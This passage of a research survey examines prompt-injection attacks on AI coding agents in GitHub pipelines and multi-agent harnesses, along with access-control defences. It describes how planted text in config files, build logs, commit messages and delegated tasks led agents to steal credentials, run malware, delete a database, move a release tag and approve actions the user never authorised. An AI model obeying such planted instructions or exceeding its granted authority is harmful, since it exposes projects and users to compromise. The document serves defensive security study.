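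### What each countermeasure costs

The researchers tested several workflow settings against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also ran five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or missing tests, to see how much useful work each setting prevented.

| Setting | Useful reviews completed | Attacks that worked | Attacks that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
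| Do not save the job token to disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, inflated costs |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four manipulated reviews, inflated costs |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks in pull request text, inflated costs |
| Accept only trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None in this test |
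| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All, although the agent could no longer merge |
| Recommended combination: no saved token, restricted tools, no Markdown | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One manipulated review, inflated costs |
| Recommended combination plus trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None in this test |

Keeping the job token off the disk is the easiest defense to adopt because it takes one line in the workflow file, stops three attacks and loses no useful reviews. It doesn't protect credentials stored elsewhere, so the Gemini attack still stole the provider key from the harness's own process.

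Restricting tools stopped all the credential thefts in this test, including that one, but it also prevented a review that needed the shell. The test covered only particular shell-based thefts, and an agent may have other ways to read the same secret, such as the file-reading tool that Microsoft (2026) used against Claude Code.

Removing Markdown files, the format of `CLAUDE.md` and its equivalents, stopped all six config-file attacks, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing legitimate documentation changes. The provider decides which files the harness trusts, so the protection could become incomplete as harnesses add new kinds of configuration. Gemini CLI already loads custom commands from another file format, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test these as attack routes.

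The author filter stopped all nine attacks, but only because they all came from people outside the trusted list. It also denies automated review to outside contributors, who may be why a project wanted it. The filter would not stop a malicious configuration file that a maintainer had already merged. Adding the other three settings lost another useful review without stopping any more attacks in this test, though they might help if an attack reached the agent through a trusted author.

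These figures come from small sets of chosen tasks. One lost review moves the usefulness score by 20 percentage points, and an attacker who knew about the defences could try an attack other than the nine tested. The results are more useful for comparing how the settings work than for predicting how often they would succeed.

### Why manipulated reviews are hard to stop

Both attacks that still worked against the recommended combination of defenses use the agent for its normal purpose. The attack that runs up costs needs no special tool because the agent only has to read and write at length. It cost about $1.11 in model usage per pull request when the model complied, so it is more of a nuisance than a serious threat to most projects.

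A manipulated review can do more harm. Restricting an agent's tools helps when an attack requires an action, such as reading a secret or running a program. But an attacker who wants the agent to leave a defect out of its review needs the agent only to be able to write the review, and a project can't remove that ability without giving up the reviewer.

Removing Markdown files blocks manipulation through those files, but an outsider can still put instructions in the pull request's description. This attack worked against the Codex reviewer with gpt-4o-mini and against Google's agent with both Flash models. It failed against the Claude models, gpt-5, gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview, so a project's choice of model matters in practice.

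Removing the agent's ability to merge limits the immediate damage, but the false review remains. A maintainer may trust it, as in Pillar's google/adk-python scenario. If another agent treats the review as permission to act, it might not be read critically by anyone, though GitInject did not test that setup.

The experiment did not test human approval before a run. None of the tested attacks can work while GitHub holds a workflow for approval, but once a maintainer approves it, the agent reads the same files with the same permissions as it would without the hold. Approval therefore protects a project only if the maintainer notices the attack before approving the run, which means checking the configuration files and the pull request's text as well as its code.

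### From a build log to an agent

GitInject used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for possible attacks. One of the model's proposals, which the researchers eventually discarded, is the closest GitInject comes to an agent-to-agent call. It targets a workflow that gives the log of a failed build to an agent and asks it to repair the code. An attacker can put instructions in that log by writing a failing test and choosing its error message.

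When the researchers submitted the change from the repository owner's account, the attack worked in all five runs. The agent wrote a faulty fix, then moved a release tag (the label that marks a published version) to the new, unreviewed code. Any project relying on that tag would have received the altered version. The agent took its instructions from the output of an ordinary automated job, which it had no reason to trust more than the pull request that caused the failure.

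When the researchers repeated the test from an outside account, the repair workflow never started. Its gate checked for a pull request in the event record, and GitHub leaves that field empty when the failed build came from a fork. They excluded the attack because it required permission to push a branch to the project. A simulated test would probably have omitted this detail of GitHub's behaviour and reported a serious vulnerability.

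The rule that stopped the outsider depends on where the branch is, not on who influenced its contents, so an agent that creates branches in the project's own repository could satisfy it. If an outsider persuaded such an agent to add the failing test, the repair agent might start and read the planted message as part of an internal build. No published GitInject run tests this chain, but agents in other experiments followed instructions from outsiders, and the repair agent followed the instructions in the log whenever its workflow ran.

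## Experiments on how agent frameworks pass on trust

GitInject's tests with project files showed that where a harness places a stranger's text can affect whether a model obeys it. A similar effect can occur when one agent gives another a task, because the second agent may receive a stranger's words as a request from its user.

Researchers have tested agent harnesses without a GitHub workflow and found good evidence that the harnesses lose information about where text came from. How much this loss leads models to follow instructions in the text is less clear, because the experiments usually changed other things at the same time.

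### Requests from a peer agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install and run malware on a virtual machine. The models included versions of GPT-4, Claude 4, Gemini, Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. In the direct test, the attacker asked an agent that could run commands to install and run the malware. In the retrieval test, an honest user asked an ordinary question, and the agent found the same request hidden in a document it searched. In the peer test, the agent that found the hidden request could not run commands, so it passed the command to a second agent that could.

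Of the 18 models, 17 ran the malware in response to a direct request, 15 in response to retrieved text, and all 18 in response to a peer agent's request. Llama 4 ran it only when the request came from a peer agent.

The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if an attack worked at least once across six prompts, each tried up to three times. A model could therefore refuse most of the time and still count as vulnerable. The table uses their detailed results to show, for seven of the models, how many of the six prompts worked by each route.

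| Model | Direct request | Retrieved text | Request from a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| All 18 models, share of prompts | About 74% | About 58% | About 81% |

Across all the models, the peer's request worked only slightly better than a direct one. The difference was large for models that usually refused, such as the two Claude models, but absent or reversed for models that would run almost anything.

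Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. That may be true, but their design does not establish it, because both the sender and the wording changed between tests. The direct and retrieved versions included text urging the model to run the command at once without asking for confirmation, which may have alerted the more cautious models. In the peer test, the second agent received the command alone, and its system prompt told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. A useful control would have been a user sending the same bare command to the same agent.

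For someone running a pipeline, the effect may matter more than the cause. An agent that forwards a stranger's request can easily drop the suspicious wording, so the request looks routine to the next agent.

In another test, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds. Direct requests and retrieved text could still make the agents add harmful commands to the tool's input. Requests from a peer agent failed on all three models because the receiving agent took only the network address from the message and ignored the rest. But when the tool used a program that can start other programs, the peer's requests worked on all three again. The command filter in google/adk-python had the same weakness.

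These results suggest that the second agent does whatever seems to fit its job and its tools. A narrow tool can therefore limit the damage even if the agent trusts the request. The percentages are dated, since all 18 models were available by July 2025.

### How delegation erases the source of an instruction

Model providers train models to weigh a message by its role. System messages, which usually come from the developer or the harness, have the most authority, followed by messages from the user. Models should treat text that a tool returns, such as the contents of a file, as information and not as instructions. This training protects an agent only if the harness labels each piece of text correctly.

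*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that harnesses can give text a higher role when they build the context for a new model session. Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a project. The agent reads a setup guide in the repository, which the harness presents as tool output. The agent then writes one of the guide's steps as a short task for a sub-agent, and the harness opens a new session with that task as the user's message. Nothing in the sub-agent's context records that the instruction came from whoever wrote the guide.

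He et al. describe the fault using three levels of authority: tool < user < system-effective. The highest level covers anything the harness places above ordinary user messages. For a piece of text *c*, *P*(*c*) is the level at which it first reached a model, and *P*har(*c*) is the level the harness gives it in a later session. The text gains privilege when *P*har(*c*) > *P*(*c*). The sub-agent sees only *P*har(*c*), so it cannot detect the change by comparing the two.

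"Privilege" here means influence over the model. The sub-agent gains no credentials from the change, but it may use its existing credentials and tools for something its parent would have refused to do.

One test used Codex with GPT-5.5 on a repository containing a server that let other people run commands on the machine. The main agent inspected the server, recognised the danger and refused to start it. In a second version, the main agent delegated the step to a sub-agent, which started the server.

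Some harnesses add automatic permission review, in which another model judges whether the user has authorised an agent's proposed actions. Codex's reviewer rated starting the server as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved it, and the reviewer was relying on text from the repository that the harness had turned into a user message.

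Delegated tasks need some authority, or sub-agents would never act on them. The harness causes the problem by giving the same label to tasks that reflect the user's wishes and tasks that an agent copied from a file.

### Results on six harnesses

He et al. tested six coding harnesses, each with a repository controlled by an attacker and a user who wanted to set up a simple to-do application. The researchers attempted 13 harmful tasks, including stealing credentials, deleting a database and giving the attacker remote access. They left the malicious code in plain view so that failures would not simply reflect a model's inability to understand it.

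For comparison, they first tried three existing prompt-injection methods that left the attacker's text at the tool level, with up to ten attempts per method. The table gives the best result of the three. The last two columns show the share of individual attempts that succeeded through delegation. With up to ten attempts per task, all 13 tasks succeeded on every harness, both with unrestricted execution and, where available, with automatic review.

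| Harness | Model | Tasks completed by older methods | Delegation, unrestricted | Delegation, automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | Not available |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | Not available |
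| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | Not available |

The older methods' results with unrestricted execution show that these 2026 models could often resist an attack in the repository's text. With automatic review, the older methods completed no tasks.

Claude Code's rates were lower because its main agent often did not delegate the harmful task. With unrestricted execution, completing the 13 tasks took 41 attempts. The main agent delegated the harmful task in only 13 of them, and the sub-agent carried it out every time. With automatic review, 13 of 15 delegated tasks succeeded. The main agent was a much better safeguard than the sub-agent or the reviewer. In one case, a sub-agent deleted the application's database before warning the user and asking whether this was intended.

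The success rates are less precise than they look because the researchers stopped after the first success on each task. Codex's 100% is 13 successes in 13 attempts, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as about 77%. An attacker who could try several times would still have a good chance of succeeding against any of the six harnesses.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment did not isolate the effect of the role label. The delegation attack used different wording from the older methods, and the researchers adapted it separately for Claude Code. The sub-agent also lacked much of its parent's context, which may be why it obeyed. A cleaner test would give two sub-agents the same short task, one as a user's message and the other marked as text from a file.

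The reviewer's explanation is better evidence that the label matters, because it gives the user's approval as the reason for allowing a dangerous action. A model's explanation may not fully describe how it reached a decision, but this one matches the false information the harness supplied.

### When text becomes a standing instruction

Harnesses can also give text more authority than the user's messages. Many let people define custom sub-agents in a file, which the harness loads into the sub-agent's system prompt. If an outsider influences an agent that writes this file, the harness can load the outsider's text as system instructions in a later session.

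He and colleagues tested two versions of this attack. When the sub-agent's instructions openly described the harmful behaviour, OpenCode completed all 13 tasks with unrestricted execution, Qwen Code 11, Gemini CLI 8, Codex and Kimi 7 each, and Claude Code none. When the harmful code was in a separate file, every harness, including Claude Code, completed all 13.

With the harmful code in a separate file, individual attempts succeeded between 61.9% and 100% of the time, depending on the harness and whether it used automatic review. These rates apply once the malicious sub-agent is in place. Installation succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code and between 76.9% and 100% on the other harnesses, so the full attack, including installation, would succeed less often.

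With persistent goals and scheduled tasks, a harness may store a prompt that an agent wrote and later send it back as a user message, so text can change roles without a sub-agent. The researchers tested scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and goals in Codex. All 13 harmful tasks succeeded in each case.

The permission reviewer does not always see these stored prompts. In Claude Code, for example, a scheduled prompt reaches the working agent but not the reviewer. This might help, because the reviewer would have no false approval to rely on. The researchers tested this route only with unrestricted execution, so their tests do not show how the reviewer would respond.

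### Which sources a harness trusts

In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) searched for similar faults in 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Their program used a model to find possible sources of text in each harness's code. It then put random markers in those sources and intercepted the harness's requests to see which role each marker received. It confirmed 282 sources, of which 183 (65%) entered the context as system messages.

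Harnesses differed in the level of trust they assigned to project instruction files. Codex and Claude Code loaded these files as user messages, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code loaded them as system messages. Config-file injection may therefore be more effective in some harnesses than in others, even with the same file and model.

When Claude Code started in a Git repository, it placed the five most recent commit messages in a system message. An outside contributor can write those commit messages, so a maintainer who checks only a pull request's code and configuration files could miss text that the harness gives the highest authority.

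Li and colleagues also looked for ways an agent could copy text from a less trusted source into a more trusted or longer-lasting one, and identified 1,761 possible paths. With GPT-5.5, the harness later loaded the copied text on 1,315 of those paths, and the model followed it on 1,034. To check that the effect persisted, the program removed the original instruction and started a new session with an unrelated task.

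The copied instructions were harmless, such as adding a greeting to a reply. The results are good evidence that text can move into a trusted position, but a model might refuse a dangerous instruction placed there. He et al. provide stronger evidence of harmful behaviour, but for fewer routes.

An agent can also change settings that affect later sessions. Ten of the 12 harnesses let an agent change its own configuration when it ran without step-by-step approval, while Claude Code and Aider still asked the user. Agents on the same machine can also affect one another because nine of the harnesses load skills from a shared folder in the user's home directory, and some read folders created for another company's agent.

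### Vendor responses and possible repairs

In their August 2026 paper, He and colleagues report no vendor replies and propose no fix. Li and colleagues reported their findings to all 12 projects. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the risks. These responses do not show whether the companies have fixed the role change at delegation that He and colleagues tested.

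Li and colleagues recommend that each harness come with a published list of the sources it loads, the role each receives, and how long it lasts. This would help maintainers decide which files to protect. The researchers are also discussing with vendors whether to load fewer sources and filter out malicious instructions.

A sub-agent could not learn from a published list where a particular request came from. The diagnosis by He and colleagues suggests a more direct fix, in which the harness records each text's origin and passes that record to the sub-agent and the permission reviewer. Access-control systems for multi-agent software address a related problem by limiting the authority one agent can pass to another.

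Keeping an accurate record of sources would be difficult because agents rewrite what they read. If an agent combines a user's request with a step from a file, the harness may be unable to trace each word to its source. The harness could give the whole task the authority of its least trusted source, but that would be too restrictive for many ordinary tasks. A coding agent that has read a single untrusted file might then be unable to delegate anything useful.

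### What a sub-agent inherits

The damage from a mislabelled task also depends on the context, tools and permissions the sub-agent receives. Harnesses handle these differently.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code starts with a fresh context, while a fork inherits everything from its parent. A fresh context keeps out unrelated material, but it also keeps out evidence that could help the sub-agent judge a request. A fork would have more of that evidence, but it would also inherit any hostile text its parent had read.

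A sub-agent can inherit its parent's permissions without inheriting the parent's context. The handbook warns that a sub-agent's own permission setting has no effect if its parent accepts edits automatically, bypasses permission checks or uses automatic mode. Interactive sessions usually start in automatic mode. A maintainer could therefore give a sub-agent a restrictive setting, only for it to run with its parent's more permissive one.

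*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes separate OpenCode sub-agents for building, planning, exploring and general work. The harness enforces a set of tool permissions for each type. These limits are stronger than those in google/adk-python, where only a written rule restricted the issue-analysis agent.

Other harnesses provide different controls. Gemini CLI gives each sub-agent its own turn limit and deadline. These can shorten an attack but don't restrict what the sub-agent can do during it. OpenHands records delegation in the same event history as the agent's other actions, which should help someone reconstruct an attack but doesn't prevent one.

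A sub-agent that starts with a fresh context may still receive text written by outsiders. Li and colleagues found that Kimi CLI automatically gives its exploring sub-agent recent commit messages and branch information. In a repository with outside contributions, this might include an outsider's text even if the parent agent never put it in the task.

Restricting a sub-agent's tools does not remove credentials from the machine, since sub-agents in a pipeline job normally run on the same runner as their parent. Sub-agents provide much better protection when they have separate credentials and environments as well as different instructions.

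### Which results should apply to pipelines

The role change at delegation should carry over most directly to CI/CD pipelines. Projects already run Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in their workflows, and moving a harness to a CI runner still leaves no record of where a task came from. A pipeline agent that never delegates, schedules tasks or stores goals would not be exposed to these particular routes.

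Many workflows copy an issue's title and body straight into the agent's prompt, which gives an outsider's text a high role even without delegation. Passing only the issue number, as Wang and colleagues recommend, should make the harness present the issue as tool output. But if the agent then delegates part of the issue to a sub-agent, the harness may present that part as a user's request.

A workflow can erase a message's source in the same way. In google/adk-python, the dispatching workflow passed a comment from adk-bot to the Gemini agent as its prompt. The workflow did not include the information that the comment originated with an outsider, so even a harness that tracked the source of every message perfectly could not have detected this. Protecting delegation only inside the harness would therefore leave calls between workflows exposed.

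The reported success rates are much less likely to carry over to CI/CD pipelines. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the attacker controlled repository files and could make up to ten attempts, while an outsider attacking a pipeline may control only an issue or a proposed change. Several of the harmful tasks also assume a developer's computer with email access, login sessions or connections to other machines. A short-lived runner may have none of these, although it may hold a publishing credential that is more valuable to an attacker.

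On Kimi, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, a sub-agent occasionally inspected the malicious script and asked the user for confirmation. In an unattended pipeline, nobody would answer, so the run might stop safely. But that protection is lost if the project configures its agent to proceed without approval. A permission reviewer is also a poor substitute for a person if it trusts mislabelled text.

The persistence results depend on the runner. GitHub's own runners normally start each job on a fresh machine, so a changed setting in the home directory should disappear when the job ends. It could survive if the project runs jobs on its own machine, or if the workflow saves the affected files in a cache, an artifact or the repository.

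## Formal accounts of delegated authority and the systems built on them

Even a harness that recorded the source of every request would need a rule to decide what each request may do. Most rules researchers have proposed go back to Hardy's confused deputy. The strictest would have stopped the comment that started the fixing agent in google/adk-python, but it would also stop much of the work maintainers want agents to do.

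### Why checking the caller failed

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write anywhere in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The compiler also wrote debugging information to any file the user named, and when a user named the billing file in that same directory, the compiler overwrote it.

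The operating system checked which program made the request, and the check passed because the compiler had a licence. But the system couldn't tell whether the compiler was writing on its own behalf or on the user's.

Hardy considers several checks the compiler might have made and rejects them all. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write to its own directory either, because some users might have legitimate access to it. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added another sensitive file.

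Tymshare tried letting the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using. This would have protected the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the change did not cover authority over things other than files.

Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no such capability to supply, so the compiler would not need to check whether the request was proper.

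The gate in google/adk-python made the same kind of check as Tymshare's operating system, and adk-bot passed it. In a capability design, the request would instead carry a specific permission, such as permission to add one label to one issue.

Capabilities protect less well when the deputy is a language model that holds several of them. The compiler's code would always use the user's capability to write the user's output, but an agent chooses which capability to use after reading an outsider's text, and may choose wrongly. Most of the protection then comes from giving the agent very few capabilities for each task.

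### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, represent permissions as a graph *G* = (**S**, **R**). The set **S** contains users, agents, tools and files, and a pair (*s*₁, *s*₂) belongs to **R** if *s*₁ may access or influence *s*₂. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for a user and both of these conditions hold:

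(*s*user, *s*target) ∉ **R** and (*s*agent, *s*target) ∈ **R**

The user lacks a permission that the agent has, and the agent uses it on the user's behalf. In their example, an employee who cannot access the personnel database asks for everyone's salary from an agent that can.

This definition assumes that the system has authenticated the user and the user commands the agent. In a pipeline, the outsider has only written an issue, and the fixing agent appears to act for the triage agent or its account. Siu and colleagues classify harmful instructions from unauthenticated sources separately, as indirect prompt injection. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't specify how authorisation should pass from one agent to another, so anyone applying the condition to a pipeline must first decide whose permissions count.

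### Three parties and two rules

Consider an outsider *O*, a triage agent *T* and a fixing agent *F* with these permissions:

- *P*(*O*) = {read, comment}
- *P*(*T*) = {read, comment, label, start *F*}
- *P*(*F*) = {read, comment, run commands, push a branch}

The outsider writes an issue that leads *T* to request a malicious "fix", and *F* pushes a branch containing it. Pushing is in *P*(*F*) but not in *P*(*O*), so *F* is a confused deputy if it counts as acting for the outsider.

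A last-sender rule checks only the party that delivered the request. *T* delivered it and has permission to start *F*, so the rule lets *F* run with all its permissions. GitHub's author-association check works this way when an agent's account posts the comment.

An every-source rule permits an action only if every party that contributed to the request's content may take it. If *C* is the set of those parties, the permitted actions are the intersection of *P*(*s*) for all *s* in *C*. Here *C* = {*O*, *T*}, and *P*(*O*) ∩ *P*(*T*) = {read, comment}. That set does not include starting *F*, so the attack ends before *F* runs. Siu and colleagues apply a similar rule to data. When a tool call's argument draws on several sources, each source must have permission to send data to the destination. The example extends that idea to requests between agents.

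The table adds a maintainer *M*, who holds every permission.

| Request | Sources of its content | Last-sender rule | Every-source rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* asks the outsider for more detail | *O*, *T* | Allowed | Allowed |
| *T* asks *F* to carry out the malicious fix | *O*, *T* | Allowed | Blocked |
| *T* labels the outsider's issue | *O*, *T* | Allowed | Blocked |
| *M* gives *F* a task unrelated to the issue | *M* | Allowed | Allowed |
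| *M* asks *F* to fix the bug described in the issue | *M*, *O* | Allowed | Blocked |

The every-source rule blocks the attack, but it also blocks two ordinary tasks. The triage agent can't label issues from strangers, though labeling them is a common reason for having such an agent, and the fixing agent can't repair any bug that a stranger reports.

Siu and colleagues allow an unauthenticated source to influence an action if the action serves the authorised task. This would let *M*'s repair go ahead. They leave the decision about whether an action serves the task to an oracle, an ideal function that real systems can only approximate. A patch that fixes the bug but also adds a hidden flaw might pass.

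Approximating the oracle can also prevent agents from completing legitimate tasks. Siu and colleagues cite AgentDojo results for a prompt-injection detector that they count among the closer approximations. In that benchmark of simulated applications, the detector reduced successful attacks by 86%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 69.0% to 41.5%.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the underlying goal as letting information influence a decision without granting authority. The fixing agent could then use an issue to find where the program crashes without gaining authority from it to change the release workflow. Both rules in the table treat the request as a whole, so neither makes that distinction.

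### The chance that a two-step attack succeeds

Suppose, for illustration, that an injection succeeds against the triage agent with probability 0.3 and, once passed on, against the fixing agent with probability 0.5. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If an outsider makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.15)¹⁰, or about 0.80. The extra step halves the chance for each attempt but protects much less against someone who keeps trying.

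Repeated attempts are probably not independent, however, because in each set of identical GitInject runs on GitHub, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) also found the same rates of unsafe actions with three different random seeds, and caution that trials sharing the same tasks are not independent.

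In the extreme case, a probability of 0.15 could mean that the attack always works on 15% of projects and never works on the others. The chance of success against any one project would then still be 0.15 after ten identical attempts. An outsider who rewrites the text after each failure could have a much higher chance, especially if the triage agent's public comments show which wording got through.

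Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if 0.5 is the chance that the second step succeeds once the first has. If both agents use the same model, text that deceives one may be more likely to deceive the other, so multiplying separately measured rates would understate the risk. Multiplying them could also overstate the risk, because the triage agent might reword the request and drop the part that would have deceived the fixing agent.

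### Mandatory access control

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control to agents. The system enforces rules that agents can't change, whatever text they have read.

SEAgent builds a graph of the messages and tool calls that connect users, agents, tools and document databases. Administrators label each agent as trusted or unverified and each tool by how sensitive its actions are. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for a forbidden path. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, even if the request passes through trusted agents.

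On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent. But both tests covered injected tool results and documents, not calls between agents.

Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for confused deputy attacks and relied on a case study to test SEAgent against them. A malicious web-browsing agent asked a trusted smart-lock agent to unlock a front door, and SEAgent blocked the unlocking tool because the request had come from an unverified agent. The case study shows that the mechanism can work but does not give a success rate.

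SEAgent's drawbacks varied between tests. It raised two false alarms on a set of everyday tasks, both after an agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled untrusted. With its memory component on, SEAgent averaged 68.29% accuracy, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. On tasks that needed two tools, accuracy fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, and the system used about a third more tokens.

In longer conversations between several agents, SEAgent used 32% to 39% fewer tokens than the baseline because its memory component passed on only relevant history. That test ran without labels and policies, so it doesn't show how much legitimate multi-agent work the policies would block.

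SEAgent's rule for confused deputies might not have caught the ADK chains. The triage agent belonged to the project, so a maintainer would probably have labelled it trusted. SEAgent's rule against paths from untrusted external content to sensitive tools fits the case better. But SEAgent clears its graph after each round of work, and a GitHub comment starts the next agent in a separate workflow. SEAgent could detect the full path only if something carried the record of the first workflow into the second.

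*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) reports a test in which its system carried an "untrusted" mark from one agent's message into another agent's context and blocked the second agent's critical call. The protection applies only to channels the system controls, which in a pipeline would have to include GitHub comments, job outputs and shared files.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans which tools to call and in what order. That model sees only the user's request. A separate model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only return information, such as a name or a date.

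CaMeL also attaches a capability to each value. According to *SPA* (2026), this capability records where the value came from and who may receive it, and each tool can have its own policy for using such values. For example, a payment tool could accept an account number only from a trusted source. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which give their holder access to a resource, CaMeL's describe a piece of data.

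*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a rival system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. With both systems, all 105 attacks failed against every model tested, even with the data policies turned off. This suggests that separating the plan from the untrusted text was enough to stop those attacks.

CaMeL's main drawback was that it completed fewer tasks. ELBA completed roughly twice as many with policies on and about 15% more with them off. The comparison covers one group of tasks and comes from the team that built ELBA, so it is weak evidence of how CaMeL would perform elsewhere.

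An attacker may still be able to change the data that a fixed plan uses. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated home where the owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. An injected instruction in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's, so the agent carried out the correct steps in the correct order but gave the attacker access. A policy that rejected IDs from messages might have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the owner's request. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which gives a formal account of information flow in agents, also reports weaknesses in CaMeL's defences.

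The same problem would arise with a triage agent. Its plan might be only to read a pull request and post a reply, but the reply's wording depends on what the outsider wrote. If the reply begins with a command that triggers another workflow, the triage agent starts a second agent while still following its plan. CaMeL would need a policy that treats posting a comment as a possible way to start an agent.

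A bug-fixing agent is harder to protect with a fixed plan because it can't identify which files to change until it has read the bug report and the code. Zhou and Zhang describe the general difficulty that agents often can't determine what to do until they see intermediate results, so the plan is incomplete when the user delegates the task.

### Containing an agent that has already failed

Safin and colleagues tested what happens when a reviewing agent stops doing its job. In their four-agent system, a supervisor assigns a task, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor changes an email database. The executor acts only if it receives a signed, single-use token for that task and a separate policy check permits the action. The check considers only the action and the resources involved, so text that deceives an agent cannot influence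 the result.

The experiment ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with three random seeds. One attack replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals. Every unsafe action went ahead without the token and policy checks, but none did when both were in place, even though the validator was still compromised. The forged approvals were built into the test, so the results measure containment, not how easily a model can be deceived.

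Safin and colleagues then tested the two checks separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The token alone stopped nothing, because the attacker could sign forged approvals. They note that a signature establishes where an approval came from, not whether the action is permitted. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action. They ran this comparison with only one seed, but the result follows from the design.

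The distinction applies closely to google/adk-python, where the gate needed to check whether a comment that adk-bot produced from an outsider's issue should be allowed to start a repair. Stronger proof that the comment came from adk-bot would not have helped.

In a second attack, a retrieved document contained a forged approval. A working validator approved no unsafe actions, but the forgery led it to block 49% of legitimate tasks. Adding another model to remove the forged claims before validation reduced this to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of unsafe tasks, but the policy check blocked all of them. The forged approvals were conspicuous, and subtler ones might be harder to remove.

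The policy's perfect result also needs caution because the main version copied the safety labels the researchers used to score the experiment. A hand-written version that did not use those labels contained the attacks equally well, but the same team wrote both versions. Writing a policy for a coding agent would be harder. A policy can prevent the agent from changing release workflows, but if it allows edits to a source file, it can't easily block malicious edits while allowing good repairs.

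### Narrowing authority at each handover

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, hold that a secure system should prevent an agent from using more authority than someone has delegated to it, even when an attacker fully controls the output of the agent's model. They derive eight requirements from this standard. The most important for pipelines are that each request can be traced to a person's authorisation, authority only narrows at each handover, and software outside the model makes the access decisions. The rest cover stolen credentials, expiry, key rotation, revocation and audit records.

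They compared these requirements with three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and with MCP's authorisation specification. The three frameworks met none of the requirements by default. The MCP specification fully met one requirement, for short-lived credentials, and partly met five others. It did not require authority to narrow at each handover.

The evidence is uneven because Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted test in LangGraph but only inspected the code of the other two frameworks and read the MCP specification. None of the three frameworks claims to provide authorisation, so the finding is a warning to developers who assume it is built in.

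Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that sits between agents and their tools. When one agent delegates a task, the broker issues a token limited to that task and tied to the receiving agent's workload identity, which identifies the running software. The broker checks the token before every tool call.

Across 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 with a shared credential. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, and each authorisation check took about 2.6 microseconds. The size of the gap depends on the size of the simulated environment, so the more useful result is that adding tools did not increase what a compromised sub-agent could reach with the broker.

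Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker. They did not test it with a live model or measure how much legitimate work it would block. The time per check is therefore a small part of the likely overhead, which would also include running the broker and defining a suitable permission for each task.

A stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. This could easily happen in a pipeline, because an injected agent with a shell already runs inside the job that holds the token. Tying a token to a job protects against theft from outside the job, but a compromised agent inside it can still do anything the token's permissions allow, so those permissions need to be narrow.

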